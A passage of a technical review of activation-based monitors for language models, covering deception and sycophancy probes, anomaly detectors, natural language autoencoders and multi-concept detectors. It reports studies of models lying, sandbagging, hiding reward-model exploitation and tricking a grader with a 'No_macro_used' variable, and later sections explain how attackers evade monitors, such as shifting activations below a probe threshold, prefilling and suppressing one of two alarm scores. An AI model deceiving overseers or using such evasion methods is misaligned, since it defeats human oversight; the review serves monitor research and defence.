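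They averaged the layer-14 activations for each character and ran PCA on the averages. Although PCA used no labels, the top component separated the deceptive characters from the honest ones and placed the ordinary assistant near the honest group. To build a monitor, they projected the activations of a deception dataset onto the top three components and trained a logistic regression on those three numbers. They made a second set of coordinates for sycophancy from characters such as a flatterer and a blunt adviser.

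They then trained probes on each of five deception datasets and tested each probe on all five, and did the same with five sycophancy datasets. Probes in persona coordinates transferred better than probes on full activations for most pairs of different datasets. The sycophancy datasets formed two clusters. Ordinary probes worked well within a cluster but poorly between clusters, and persona coordinates helped most between clusters. Coordinates from all the characters together also improved many transfers between deception and sycophancy.

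The persona coordinates sometimes did worse when the training and test examples came from the same dataset. In the two-coordinate example, dropping style also lowered the training AUROC from 0.999 to 0.921. A designer who knows that a monitor will run only on familiar data, and that the cues are sure to persist, should therefore keep them.

The gains over full activations are hard to interpret without a control. If a probe transfers with an AUROC of 0.3, it usually ranks safe actions as more suspicious than unsafe ones. Replacing it with a random direction would raise the AUROC to about 0.5 on average, a gain of 0.2, even though the new monitor detects nothing. The largest gains in this study were on pairs that started out weak, so this effect could account for some of them.

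Mahadik and Skapars therefore included two controls. One projects the activations onto a random subspace, which shows how much of the gain comes from discarding dimensions of any kind. The other uses principal components of the training dataset, which shows whether it matters that the coordinates came from personas. They conclude only that persona coordinates generalise better than full activations. Showing that personas supply especially good directions would require persona coordinates to beat both controls clearly and consistently. They also tried several families of characters, so part of the gain may come from choosing one that suited these datasets.

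Comparing persona coordinates with full activations is also difficult because the persona probe uses hundreds of extra responses by honest and deceptive characters, while the ordinary probe is trained on only one dataset. An ordinary probe trained on that dataset and the persona responses together might transfer just as well. If so, the improvement would come from broader data rather than from reading fewer directions.

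### Varying the training data instead

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for training probes on broader data. Kumar tested Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Probes trained on ordinary text reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on similar text, but their performance collapsed when the writing style changed in any of eight ways. Kumar then added examples in several styles to the training data for the models with 4 and 27 billion parameters. On styles absent from training, the new probes had average AUROCs of 0.979 and 0.983, respectively.

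The recovery at 27 billion parameters suggests that ordinary probes had done worse on larger models because of narrow training data, rather than because larger models represent deception in a way that is harder to read. Kumar also checked whether the probes merely tracked how uncertain the model was about its next word. Removing the part of the probes' scores that this uncertainty could predict lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004.

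Kumar tested for a linear subspace of deception and found no significant dimensions within any single type of deception, yet probes with five or more dimensions recovered the signal. One dimension gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80. Kumar's explanation is that deception is spread over many features, each too weak to pass the test alone.

Features that are weak individually can detect deception well when combined. Suppose 20 independent features each separate honest from deceptive responses by half a standard deviation. Each feature alone has an AUROC of 0.64, which is easy to mistake for chance in a small sample. Their sum separates the classes by 0.5 × √20 ≈ 2.2 standard deviations, for an AUROC of 0.94.

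But that sum is a single direction, and so are Kumar's original linear probes, which reached 0.998. So the poor result with one dimension shows only that one component chosen in advance is unlikely to be the right direction. A designer who keeps only components that pass a significance test could discard the entire signal.

Style is also easier to vary than deception itself. Kumar found that transfer between types of deception failed too, and that a poor choice of layer did not explain the failure. Training on several styles solved the problem of new styles, but that doesn't show that the same probes would recognise a new type of lie.

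### When one kind of example covers another

Whether broader data helps also depends on what the monitor is meant to detect. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma 3 27B for three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Each concept covers several kinds of conversation. For example, high-stakes situations occur in medical notes and in records of an AI using software tools. Failures to follow instructions include needless refusals and answers based on an old document after the user has supplied a new one.

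On real conversations, a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others had a median AUROC of 0.87 for high-stakes situations, 0.75 for harmful replies and 0.59 for instructions. Checkervarty also removed one kind at a time from the full training set and tested on the missing kind. Training on the remaining examples gave 95% of the usual improvement for high-stakes situations, but only 51% for instructions.

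For all three concepts, the differences between class means for the various kinds of conversation were about equally close to perpendicular to each other, so these angles did not indicate which concept would transfer well. Ordinary cosines were also a limited guide in Ying and colleagues' study of truth.

Once a kind is in the training set, a probe needs few examples of it. For a single kind, 7 to 17 examples were typically enough for half of the achievable gain under every concept. For the full mixture of kinds, the median was 22 for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies, and 164 for instructions. Checkervarty gives a rule of thumb for how many times more examples a mixture needs than a single kind does:

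R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

Here K is the number of kinds, and T is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others. If transfer is perfect, T = 1 and R = 1, so examples of one kind are enough for all of them. If transfer is no better than chance, T = 0.5 and R = K, so each kind needs its own examples. For instructions, with K = 6 and T = 0.59, the rule gives R = 5.1, and the measured median was 4.7. The rule came within a factor of two of the measured value for 12 of the 14 kinds of real conversation.

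More examples without more variety can make a monitor worse. Checkervarty had four language models write training conversations. With Llama 3.3 70B, increasing the number of instruction examples from 80 to 590 lowered the monitor's average AUROC from 0.778 to 0.712 when the prompt described only the concept. When the prompt also listed the kinds of conversation in the test, the same increase raised the average from 0.803 to 0.879. With each of the other three models, the monitor improved with more examples under both prompts, but it did better when the prompt listed the kinds. Listing them requires knowing what the test contains, which a designer can't know for an unforeseen task.

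### Where variety did not help

Two studies of lying found little benefit from more varied data. Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the Goldowsky-Dill probe with the more varied instruction pairs from Natarajan and colleagues and tested both versions on prompted lies. With the varied pairs, median balanced accuracy across their models fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81. (Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest responses let through, so 0.5 is chance.) The effect differed even between closely related models, with accuracy rising from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B and falling from 0.95 to 0.82 on Qwen 3.5 27B.

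In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published by Anthropic, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained on many more examples. They collected about 200,000 labelled responses in 12 settings, including false statements under pressure, sandbagging and agreeing with a mistaken user. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and answer whether the assistant had lied. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on types of lie included in training but stayed at 0.70 to 0.75 on other types, and combining datasets did not help.

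Detectors transferred better to tasks that superficially resembled the ones they were trained on. Detectors trained on one kind of false denial of ability also caught models that played chess badly on purpose, since both involve claiming to be unable to do something. But detectors trained on other types of lie caught almost no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

These detectors are fine-tuned language models, not probes, so the study doesn't compare wide monitors with narrow ones. It shows that a detector much more flexible than a linear probe can learn the surface form of each setting, even when it is trained on several settings at once. Kumar's probes had an easier task, since only the style changed, not the deception.

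The labels may also be part of the problem. A language model with full information changed about a quarter of them when it checked them. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that some of the remaining "lies" are not lies from the model's point of view. A model playing a company spokesperson might hold different beliefs while in the role, and a model that changes its answer to agree with a user may do so automatically. If the label "lie" covers several unrelated processes, they may share no direction for a monitor to find, whatever subspace or data its designer picks.

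### Lies from prompts and lies from training

A monitor may also have to handle dishonesty that comes from a model's training, but most test data comes from prompts that tell a model to lie. Cooney and colleagues compared the two. For prompted lies, they tested 31 open models, from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, on trivia questions that each model could answer correctly. The prompts gave 64 different reasons or instructions to lie. Every detector they tried worked better on more capable models.

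For lies that come from training, the researchers fine-tuned two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters into 13 versions with hidden behaviours. One version believes the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately gets maths questions wrong when they are in English. A model trained to make false statements might believe them, so they kept only responses in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also checked for the belief on new tasks, for example by seeing whether the model used feminine word forms when translating a user's sentence into French.

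They trained a new Goldowsky-Dill probe for each of the 13 versions, so the failures did not come from reusing an old probe on a changed model. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on prompted lies in the corresponding models to 0.52, and the AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75.

The balanced accuracy makes the probe look less useful than it was, because the direction carried some information, though not enough for a strict threshold. If scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 with the best threshold, but only 0.54 with a threshold that flags 1% of honest responses. Cooney and colleagues had set their threshold to flag 1% of ordinary responses.

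Their second probe, the follow-up probe, reads the activation at the model's yes/no answer when it is asked "did you lie?" after each response. Its balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.65, and its AUROC from 0.87 to 0.75. To find out why the two probes failed, the researchers also gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender secret through a prompt. The Goldowsky-Dill probe's balanced accuracy was at chance there too, so it failed on this kind of lie whether the secret came from fine-tuning or a prompt. The follow-up probe's balanced accuracy was 0.85, so its failure seems to come from the fine-tuning.

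A language model that read the reasoning did best on the 13 versions, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It had an advantage because the researchers had selected responses whose reasoning showed the belief. For future probes, they recommend training on many models with different hidden behaviours and reading more than one layer, for instance by combining several. Reading more layers would widen the monitor rather than narrow it. The researchers tested neither suggestion, and based them on how little they gained from tuning probes on a single layer.

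### Choosing a subspace or widening the data

In the two-coordinate example, more varied training data improves the full probe without dropping either coordinate. Suppose a tenth of the training examples have the style that normally goes with the opposite decision. Style now varies more within each class and differs less between classes, so the best linear direction changes from (1, 2) to about (1, 0.66). When all responses are equally formal, the probe's AUROC rises from 0.736 to 0.88. With a quarter of the examples reversed, the direction is (1, 0.25) and the AUROC is 0.915, almost as good as the 0.921 of the decision coordinate alone.

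So a designer who suspects that a probe relies on a particular cue should usually add training examples in which that cue doesn't predict whether an action is safe. The designer then doesn't have to decide which directions to discard, and the probe can still use other dimensions to cancel noise. Kumar's result with new styles suggests that the examples don't have to match the eventual change exactly.

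Choosing a subspace makes more sense when the designer can't produce such examples. Yoo and Skapars's judge could reject a component about medical leave without anyone writing deceptive responses on other subjects. But their best result without target labels comes from one model and one training set, and the method helped much less on sandbagging. A fair comparison would give the same extra information to a narrow monitor and to one that reads the full activation, and none of these studies did that.

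Some failures on new tasks depend on neither choice. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and tested them on cyberattack requests buried in very long ones. A linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 99% of these requests, because a few harmful tokens barely change the average of a long prompt. A linear probe that takes the highest moving average instead missed 2%, but its false alarms on long harmless prompts rose from 0.5% to 14%. A more elaborate way of combining tokens reduced both error rates to about 3% or less, still with training only on short prompts. They conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable probe design and diverse training data.

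A designer who has several kinds of deception in the training set could also use them to choose the subspace. The search that Yoo and Skapars ran needs labels from a task outside the probe's training data, but that task doesn't have to be the one the monitor will face. The designer could hold out one known kind of deception at a time and keep only the components that help detect it. This would remove cues specific to a single dataset, but not a cue that all the known kinds share, such as a prompt that tells the model to lie.

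## What is lost by ignoring the rest of the activation?

A monitor that reads k directions reduces each activation to k numbers and computes its score from those. Two activations with the same k numbers get the same score, however much they differ elsewhere. To write this exactly, let the columns of U be the chosen directions and let f be whatever the monitor computes from the projection. For any vector n at right angles to all the chosen directions, Uᵀn = 0, so

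f(Uᵀ(x + n)) = f(Uᵀx + Uᵀn) = f(Uᵀx)

This holds for every f, so replacing a simple threshold with a large neural network would not help. If the activation has 4,096 entries and k = 10, n can point anywhere in a space of 4,086 dimensions. A linear probe on the full activation has the same limit, with k = 1.

Few behaviours will leave the k numbers exactly unchanged, so the size of the change matters in practice. A shift in a random direction has on average only k/d of its squared length inside the subspace, where d is the number of entries in the activation. For k = 10 that is 0.24%, so a shift of length 20 would move the projection by only about 1. But unsafe behaviours don't shift the activation in random directions, and a new one may have much in common with those a monitor already detects.

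### Too few directions, or no examples

Sometimes a designer has examples of the right decision but gives the monitor too few directions, or a poor one. A monitor that reads only a has this problem in the imaginary model that refuses when a + b exceeds 3. The designer can detect this problem by training a wider monitor on the same examples and comparing the two, and can fix it by adding or changing a direction.

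At other times nobody has written examples of the behaviour. Adding directions may then not help, because logistic regression with a penalty on large weights gives almost no weight to a dimension that doesn't help to separate the training examples. If a new behaviour appears only in such dimensions, a probe on all 4,096 entries will miss it, just as a probe on ten directions would. The designer can't measure this loss in advance, since that would take labelled examples of the missing behaviour.

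### What one output score misses

A comparison in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit From Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of what a monitor can lose by having too few directions. The researchers asked models whether an online anecdote's author was in the wrong, once neutrally and once with a hint such as "I think the author is in the wrong". They kept the cases where the model gave the hinted answer. The monitor had to identify which of these answers were sycophantic, meaning that the model would have answered differently without the hint.

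The narrowest monitor in the comparison was the logit margin, computed from the model's output on the hinted question:

margin = log p(other answer) − log p(hinted answer)

A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final activation h (after a rescaling step) with a vector for that token, and then converts the scores to probabilities. In log-probabilities, this conversion subtracts the same amount from every score, so the margin between the two answers is (u_other − u_hinted)ᵀh, where the u's are their vectors. The margin is therefore the score along one direction at the end of the model. The model always chose the hinted answer in these cases, so only the size of the margin can help. A narrow preference for the hinted answer suggests that the model would have answered differently without the hint.

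The widest monitor had access to the stored internal states of the whole conversation, at every layer and token. Oldfield and colleagues added small trainable adapters to the model, switched them on only after the conversation had ended, and asked the model whether its reply would have changed without the hint. The table also gives the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which averages the share of alarms that are correct as the threshold varies. Random guessing would score an AUPRC equal to the share of sycophantic cases, which is 19% to 30% here.

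| Model | Margin, AUROC | Full context, AUROC | Margin, AUPRC | Full context, AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

The margin does well for a single number that needs no training. On Qwen3 14B, it ranks 8% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 4% for the full monitor, though the differences in AUROC look small. The gap in AUPRC is larger, up to 0.17, because AUPRC depends more on the highest-scoring cases, where false alarms reduce precision the most.

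Some of this gap comes from training rather than discarded directions. The full monitor was trained on thousands of examples of the question it had to answer, while the margin uses a fixed direction that separates one answer from the other. The researchers also trained monitors on the same text in a different chat format, which changes the activations. These monitors reached AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.97, so a trained model could get most of the advantage over the margin just by rereading the conversation.

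The margin was much less reliable on borderline cases, the 13% to 17% of test examples where rewording the anecdote changed whether the hint made a difference. Its AUROC was up to 0.275 lower on these than on the rest, and the full monitor did best on them in all four models.

In a second task, the model had to accept or reject a proposed code change, and a note planted in the material said that a human had already approved the change. On Qwen3 14B, the margin was nearly useless, with an AUROC of 0.56 compared with 0.94 for the full monitor. On Gemma 4 12B, the margin scored 0.82 and the full monitor 0.80, a difference within the noise. Testing only the anecdotes, or only Gemma, would not have shown a designer that the margin could fail this badly.

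### Other tokens and layers

A monitor also ignores every token and layer it doesn't read, whatever the value of k. In a prefilling attack, the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's reply, so that the model continues an answer it would otherwise refuse to begin. In most current language models, the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. A monitor that reads the end of the prompt therefore gets exactly the same activation with or without the attack. It can still flag the request if it tracks harmfulness, but if it tracks refusal, its score may indicate that the model will refuse when it goes on to comply. Reading all 4,096 dimensions at that token would not reveal the attack, but a monitor that reads the first generated tokens could in principle detect its effect.

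*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) makes a more general argument about defences that act only when an activation falls outside a benign reference region, such as a cone or a subspace. An attack whose activation lies inside the region will evade such a defence at any single layer, even if the defence checks every generated token. This is the equal-projection argument applied to a region. The paper also reported that prefilling exposed this weakness in practice and that a probe on the first generated tokens fixed it. In November 2026, Mitra added a note that errors in the evaluation code leave these experimental results unsupported. The theoretical argument still holds, but it doesn't show that prefilling, or any other known attack, puts activations inside the region.

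The best layer also differs between models. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) places the signal of implanted backdoors in the middle layers of Llama 3, the middle to late layers of Qwen and the late layers of Gemma 2. Its detector therefore covers all of them. At each layer it takes the change in the last token's activation,

δ_ℓ = h_(ℓ+1) − h_ℓ

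subtracts the average change on clean calibration data, and divides each entry by how much that entry normally varies. The length of the resulting vector is the layer's anomaly score, and the detector combines the layers' scores into one.

The clearest anomalies in that work were in dimensions that hardly vary on clean inputs. A subspace made from the top principal components, like the 100 that Yoo and Skapars started from, may discard those dimensions. Scaling each entry separately ignores correlations between entries. For example, if two entries each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, they normally rise and fall together, so a shift of (1, −1) is unusual. The entry-by-entry distance for this shift is only 1.4, whereas the full Mahalanobis distance is 3.2.

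### Looking for anything unusual

An anomaly detector on the whole activation can flag behaviour that nobody anticipated, but each dimension it reads adds noise to the distance it measures. Suppose trusted activations vary independently, with variance 1, in each of 4,096 dimensions. Their squared Mahalanobis distance from the average is then about 4,096, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 4,096) ≈ 90.5. A new behaviour that shifts the activation by 10 in some direction adds only about 100 to the squared distance. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector catches about 12% of such cases, while a monitor on the direction of the shift would catch nearly all of them.

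A monitor on an unrelated direction would do worse than either. The shift would typically move its score by 10/√4,096 ≈ 0.16 standard deviations, and the monitor would catch about 1.5% of cases if the score moved in the alarming direction. If the shift is 20, the anomaly detector catches 97% and the unrelated direction about 2%. Monitoring the whole activation therefore helps most with behaviour that looks very different from normal, and much less with subtle changes.

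*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such detectors add for behaviour outside the training data. Existing safety classifiers have trained on so many kinds of harm that it is hard to find a new one, so the researchers trained their own guard model, a language model fine-tuned to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. Its training data was about 85,000 conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure. One of the seven was lying about tools. Calls to software tools always succeeded and counted as safe in the training data, whereas in the test a call failed or the tool didn't exist, and the assistant pretended otherwise.

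The guard classifies a conversation from the activation at its last token. The Mahalanobis detector used the same activation, but measured its distance from those of safe training conversations. The researchers then added the scores together:

S = S_guard + λ S_anomaly

They chose the largest λ that did not reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations, so they never tuned it on the new failures. These are the detection rates for a guard built on Gemma 2 9B, with a threshold that flags 1% of familiar safe conversations:

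| Failure missing from training | Guard alone | Guard plus Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Lying about failed or missing tools | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |

Feng and colleagues report that the average rose from 38.8% to 44.8%, but that average includes familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, which the guard already caught 90.8% of the time. The average over the seven new failures alone rose from 31.3% to 38.1%.

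The guard caught most of the controlling replies although it had trained on none, so a guard can sometimes detect a behaviour that is absent from its training data. The tool and code failures are closer to the theoretical worst case, and reading the whole activation barely helped with them. In a plot of activations from a larger guard, built on Qwen2.5 32B, familiar conversations lay mostly along one line from safe to unsafe. Adding the Mahalanobis distance brought the largest relative gains for failures far from this line, but those gains were tiny in absolute terms. Detection of insecure code rose from 0% to 3.2%, while detection of jailbreaks rose from 32.0% to 54.2%.

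One reason may be that the activations had already lost the relevant information. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model's activations can merge cases whose differences didn't matter in training, and no monitor can then recover those differences. But a monitor using an ordinary pretrained model's activations still reached only 32% to 33% on the seven new failures, depending on how the researchers combined the tokens. None of these activations came from the assistant that wrote the replies, so the results may understate or overstate what a monitor inside that assistant could do.

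The second anomaly score was perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. It worked well on sycophancy, where flattering words run through the whole reply, but not on lies about tools, where averaging hides the few odd tokens. A guard with 1.5 billion parameters and both anomaly scores caught about as many of the new failures as a guard with 32 billion parameters and neither score.

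Unusual but harmless conversations can cause many false alarms. When the researchers translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard alone flagged none of them, the guard with perplexity flagged 10.9%, and the guard with the Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the trusted data lowered the Mahalanobis figure to 7.6% without reducing detection of the new failures. But someone has to notice each new kind of harmless conversation and confirm that it is harmless.

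The choice of anomaly score is also uncertain. Johnston and colleagues tried several others on their models with faulty rules of thumb. The local outlier factor compares how crowded the space is around an activation with how crowded it is around its neighbours. Another score counts the sparse-autoencoder features that are active now but never were on trusted data. Some detectors separated the cases well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. (An attacker who knows the detector can also look for harmful inputs with ordinary activations.)

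### Turning the activation into text

A distance can show that something is unusual, but not what it is. Natural language autoencoders describe the activation in words instead. Anthropic's Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One turns an activation h into a short text z, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards them for making the rebuilt activation ĥ close to the original, as measured by

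FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation, E is an average over many activations, and FVE is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction. Nobody tells the models which concepts to mention. They start from summaries of text written by another model, which keeps the descriptions readable.

The method has found behaviour for which nobody would have written a contrast pair. In one training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros in a script. The model used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The descriptions of its activations presented the variable as a trick to mislead a grader, although the model's output never mentioned one.

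Descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations also revealed suspicions that it was being tested. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced the suspicion in its output. For comparison, they flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both of them conversations about designing evaluations.

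In another experiment, AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that its developers had trained to exploit known flaws in a reward model (the system that scores replies during training) and to hide this. Agents with natural language autoencoders could identify the underlying cause of the model's behavior without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had features for individual symptoms, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea of exploiting the reward model.

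These descriptions don't preserve the whole activation. The versions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated had an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, so the reconstruction lacked 20% to 40% of the variance. The missing part could matter more than its size suggests. If a decision accounts for 0.1% of the variance, leaving it out of the description lowers the FVE by only 0.001, so training gives little incentive to include it. The descriptions could therefore omit anomalies in dimensions that hardly vary, like those in the backdoor work.

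Coverage also depends on which tokens and layers the method reads. On a test of whether Opus 4.6 would blackmail an engineer, suspicion appeared less often in the method's results than in the model's own output, apparently because the 50 randomly chosen tokens missed the short passage that expressed it. With the altered Haiku, autoencoders trained just before the middle layer mentioned reward models, but those trained two thirds of the way through the model did not.

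The descriptions also contain many false statements. They tend to get the theme right and the details wrong, for example by naming a historical source that the text never mentions. The researchers trust a claim more when it recurs over several tokens. Constant monitoring would also take a lot of compute, because a model as large as the one under study has to write up to about 500 tokens to describe each activation. To raise an alarm, someone still has to read the descriptions or tell a grader what to look for. The method seems better suited to audits, where it can suggest new behaviours that a designer turns into examples for a probe that needs little compute.

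### Many narrow detectors

A designer could instead try to cover more ground with many narrow detectors. GAVEL, the system built by Rozenfeld and colleagues, has 23 detectors for concepts such as threatening someone, building trust, taxation and payment tools. Logical rules combine them into nine kinds of misuse. The rule for a tax scam, for example, is

threaten AND taxation

Neither concept is suspicious enough alone, since a person may ask about tax and a character in a story may make a threat. The rule checks whether both appear anywhere in the conversation, not necessarily at the same token.

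GAVEL looks for a narrow set of concepts, but it doesn't limit itself to a few dimensions of the activations. Its classifier is a small recurrent network that reads attention outputs from several layers, five tokens at a time, and adds less than 1% to the running time of Mistral 7B. The training activations for each concept came from about 300 short example texts, which the model was told to revise while thinking about that concept. The training data included no ordinary harmless conversations.

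Each misuse category was tested on 100 conversations showing the misuse and 500 harmless ones on closely related subjects. Across the nine categories, GAVEL had an average AUROC of 0.99 and almost no false alarms. A classifier trained directly on the misuse categories averaged 0.97 but flagged 7% of the harmless conversations overall and 35% of those in the phishing category. Describing a harm as a combination of concepts therefore mainly reduced false alarms.

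GAVEL also worked in languages missing from its training examples. In four categories that the researchers translated into Spanish and Mandarin, it caught 86% to 98% of misuse and flagged at most 2% of harmless conversations. The Mahalanobis detector had trouble with Swahili, which suggests that looking for particular concepts helps a detector work in unfamiliar languages, though the two studies used different languages and tasks.

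GAVEL's results were less impressive on ordinary conversations, where it flagged 0.8% of one public collection and 8.8% of another, UltraChat. Its low rates on related harmless conversations may be partly because the same language model, GPT-4.1, wrote both the training examples and the test conversations.

Combining concepts can extend a monitor to behaviour that its training examples never showed. A designer can form 253 pairs from 23 concepts, and a new rule over existing concepts requires no retraining. In one test, a model gave medical advice while covertly promoting itself. A rule that flagged trust-building combined with healthcare caught 73% of these conversations, while GPT-4, reading the text, caught 24%. An accompanying tool writes concepts, examples and rules from a description of a harm. The resulting detectors caught 97% of the political-risk examples and about 95% of the hate-speech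 examples in existing collections.

But GAVEL can detect a harm only after someone has described it. If a behaviour involves none of the 23 concepts, or combines them in a way no rule covers, GAVEL raises no alarm.

Another experiment by Feng and colleagues indicates that a single guard trained on many failures can sometimes catch more than a set of narrower ones. For each of the seven failures, they trained six guards, each with one of the other failures added to its training data, and counted a case as caught if any of the six flagged it. They compared this with one guard trained on all six other failures together. With models of two billion parameters, the single guard caught 70% of scheming, against 36% for the six separate guards, and 23% of hidden tool calls, against 8%. The separate guards did better on lies about failed or missing tools, at 17% against 8%, and on sycophancy, at 50%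 against 43%. The comparison favored the separate guards, because each could flag 1% of safe conversations, for a total of up to 6%, while the single guard had to stay within 1%.

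## Does a monitor of few directions hold up against deliberate evasion?

In most tests so far, nobody was trying to get past the monitor. An adaptive attacker, who knows how the monitor works, can search for a request that gets a harmful answer without raising an alarm. Training can also push a model towards behaviour that its monitor misses.

### How far an activation lies from the threshold

Suppose a linear monitor raises an alarm when wᵀx is above a threshold t. For an activation that sets off the alarm, the shortest distance to the threshold is the margin:

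margin = (wᵀx − t) / ‖w‖

Moving an activation directly against w by its distance above the threshold is enough to silence the alarm, and this change is usually small compared with the activation itself. Suppose each of 4,096 entries varies with a standard deviation of 1, and unsafe behaviour shifts the activation by 4 along w. A threshold of 2.33 gives a 1% false-alarm rate and catches 95% of unsafe cases when nobody is evading the monitor. A typical unsafe activation is 1.67 above the threshold but about 64 away from the average activation, so moving it by less than 3% of that distance would silence the alarm.

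The same applies to a linear probe trained on the full activation, because it also measures the activation along only one direction. A monitor with k separate scores forces the attacker to control k numbers, but this still leaves thousands of dimensions free.

An attacker who can only write prompts can't move an activation freely. Each change to the text affects many layers and tokens, and the new prompt must still get a harmful answer. The geometry doesn't show how hard evasion is, so researchers have to test this by attacking monitors.

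### Why thousands of dimensions do not bring safety

Reading every dimension does not necessarily make a monitor safer than reading only a few. Derya and Sunar (2026) point out in *Revisiting JBShield* that attackers have already bypassed Mahalanobis detectors that read thousands of raw dimensions. They conclude that a detector's robustness does not come from the number of dimensions it reads.

One reason may be the noise that each extra dimension adds to the Mahalanobis distance. At a 1% false-alarm rate, an activation could be about 66 standard deviations from the average along one of 4,096 independent dimensions without raising an alarm, if it was exactly average along all the others. With 15 dimensions, the limit would be about 5.5 standard deviations.

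This is an extreme case, since a real prompt is unlikely to produce an activation that is average in every dimension but one. Still, a detector that takes only a few readings can set much stricter limits on them, though it ignores everything else. The defender benefits from this tradeoff if an attack has to disturb those readings to work.

### The conflict between jailbreaking and looking harmless

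The refusal direction is a natural one to monitor, since a jailbreak has to stop the model from refusing. An attacker may be able to weaken refusal enough to get an answer, but it should be harder to make a prompt containing a harmful request match a harmless one along this direction at several layers and tokens.

JBShield, an earlier defence, did not create this conflict. It computes one score for toxic content and one for signs of a jailbreak, each from the last token at a single layer, and raises an alarm only if both are high. Its developers reported that in some settings no attacks succeeded. But when Derya and Sunar adapted an attack to it, an average of 46% of the prompts got a harmful answer without raising an alarm. Recalibrating JBShield with different numbers of examples didn't solve the problem.

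An attacker can evade JBShield by lowering only one of its two scores. GAVEL's rules have the same weakness in principle, because hiding either "threaten" or "taxation" would keep the rule for tax scams from triggering. Requiring two signs reduces false alarms but gives an attacker two ways to prevent the alarm.

Derya and Sunar's replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification, measures how well activations line up with the refusal direction at three layers of Llama 3 8B and at the last five tokens of the prompt. This gives 15 readings:

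f(ℓ, p) = cos(r_ℓ, h_ℓ,p)

Here r_ℓ is the refusal direction at layer ℓ and h_ℓ,p is the activation at that layer and token p. From 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests, the researchers calculate the average and covariance of the readings for each group. The alarm score is the smaller of the two Mahalanobis distances:

M = min(d_harmless, d_harmful)

A high score therefore means the prompt resembles neither group. Plain harmful requests are not supposed to raise an alarm, because the model refuses them anyway. The method needs no examples of jailbreaks.

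The attack that defeated JBShield left a distinctive pattern in these readings. At layer 18, harmless requests had positive values, harmful ones had negative values, and the attacks were close to zero. By the last layer, the attacks had moved back towards the harmful group. The detector separated the attacks from ordinary requests with an AUROC of 0.99. It caught all 164 attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate and 81% of them at a 1% rate.

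Derya and Sunar then gave an attacker full knowledge of the detector, including its threshold. The better of two new attacks got a harmful answer without triggering an alarm for 7% of requests, and took 13 times as many search steps as the original attack on JBShield. The test used about 100 requests, so the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 14%, still far below 46%.

In Derya and Sunar's measurements, the attacks lie between the harmful and harmless groups at layer 18. Moving further towards the harmless group should therefore help an attacker both suppress refusal and match the harmless profile at that layer. Their argument that suppressing refusal pushes the layer-18 activation away from the harmless profile may therefore not be quite right. The mismatch between layers is a better explanation for why the attacks stand out.

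The paper says part of the attack's objective pulls the readings towards the harmless group, but the printed formula pushes them away from it. This may be a misprint. If the code uses the same formula, though, the 7% comes from a weaker attack than intended.

The results cover one model and attacks that add an optimised string of text to the request. The fully informed attacker had at most 600 search steps per request and could change only text, not the model's internal numbers. The new detector caught only 58% of jailbreaks that another language model had rewritten until they sounded natural, while JBShield caught 77%. For another family of natural-sounding jailbreaks, the figures were 72% and 97%. JBShield had the advantage of 30 examples of each kind of attack, but the new detector still protects mainly against attacks that disturb the refusal readings in an unusual way, which a fluent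 request may not do.

### Looking earlier in the prompt

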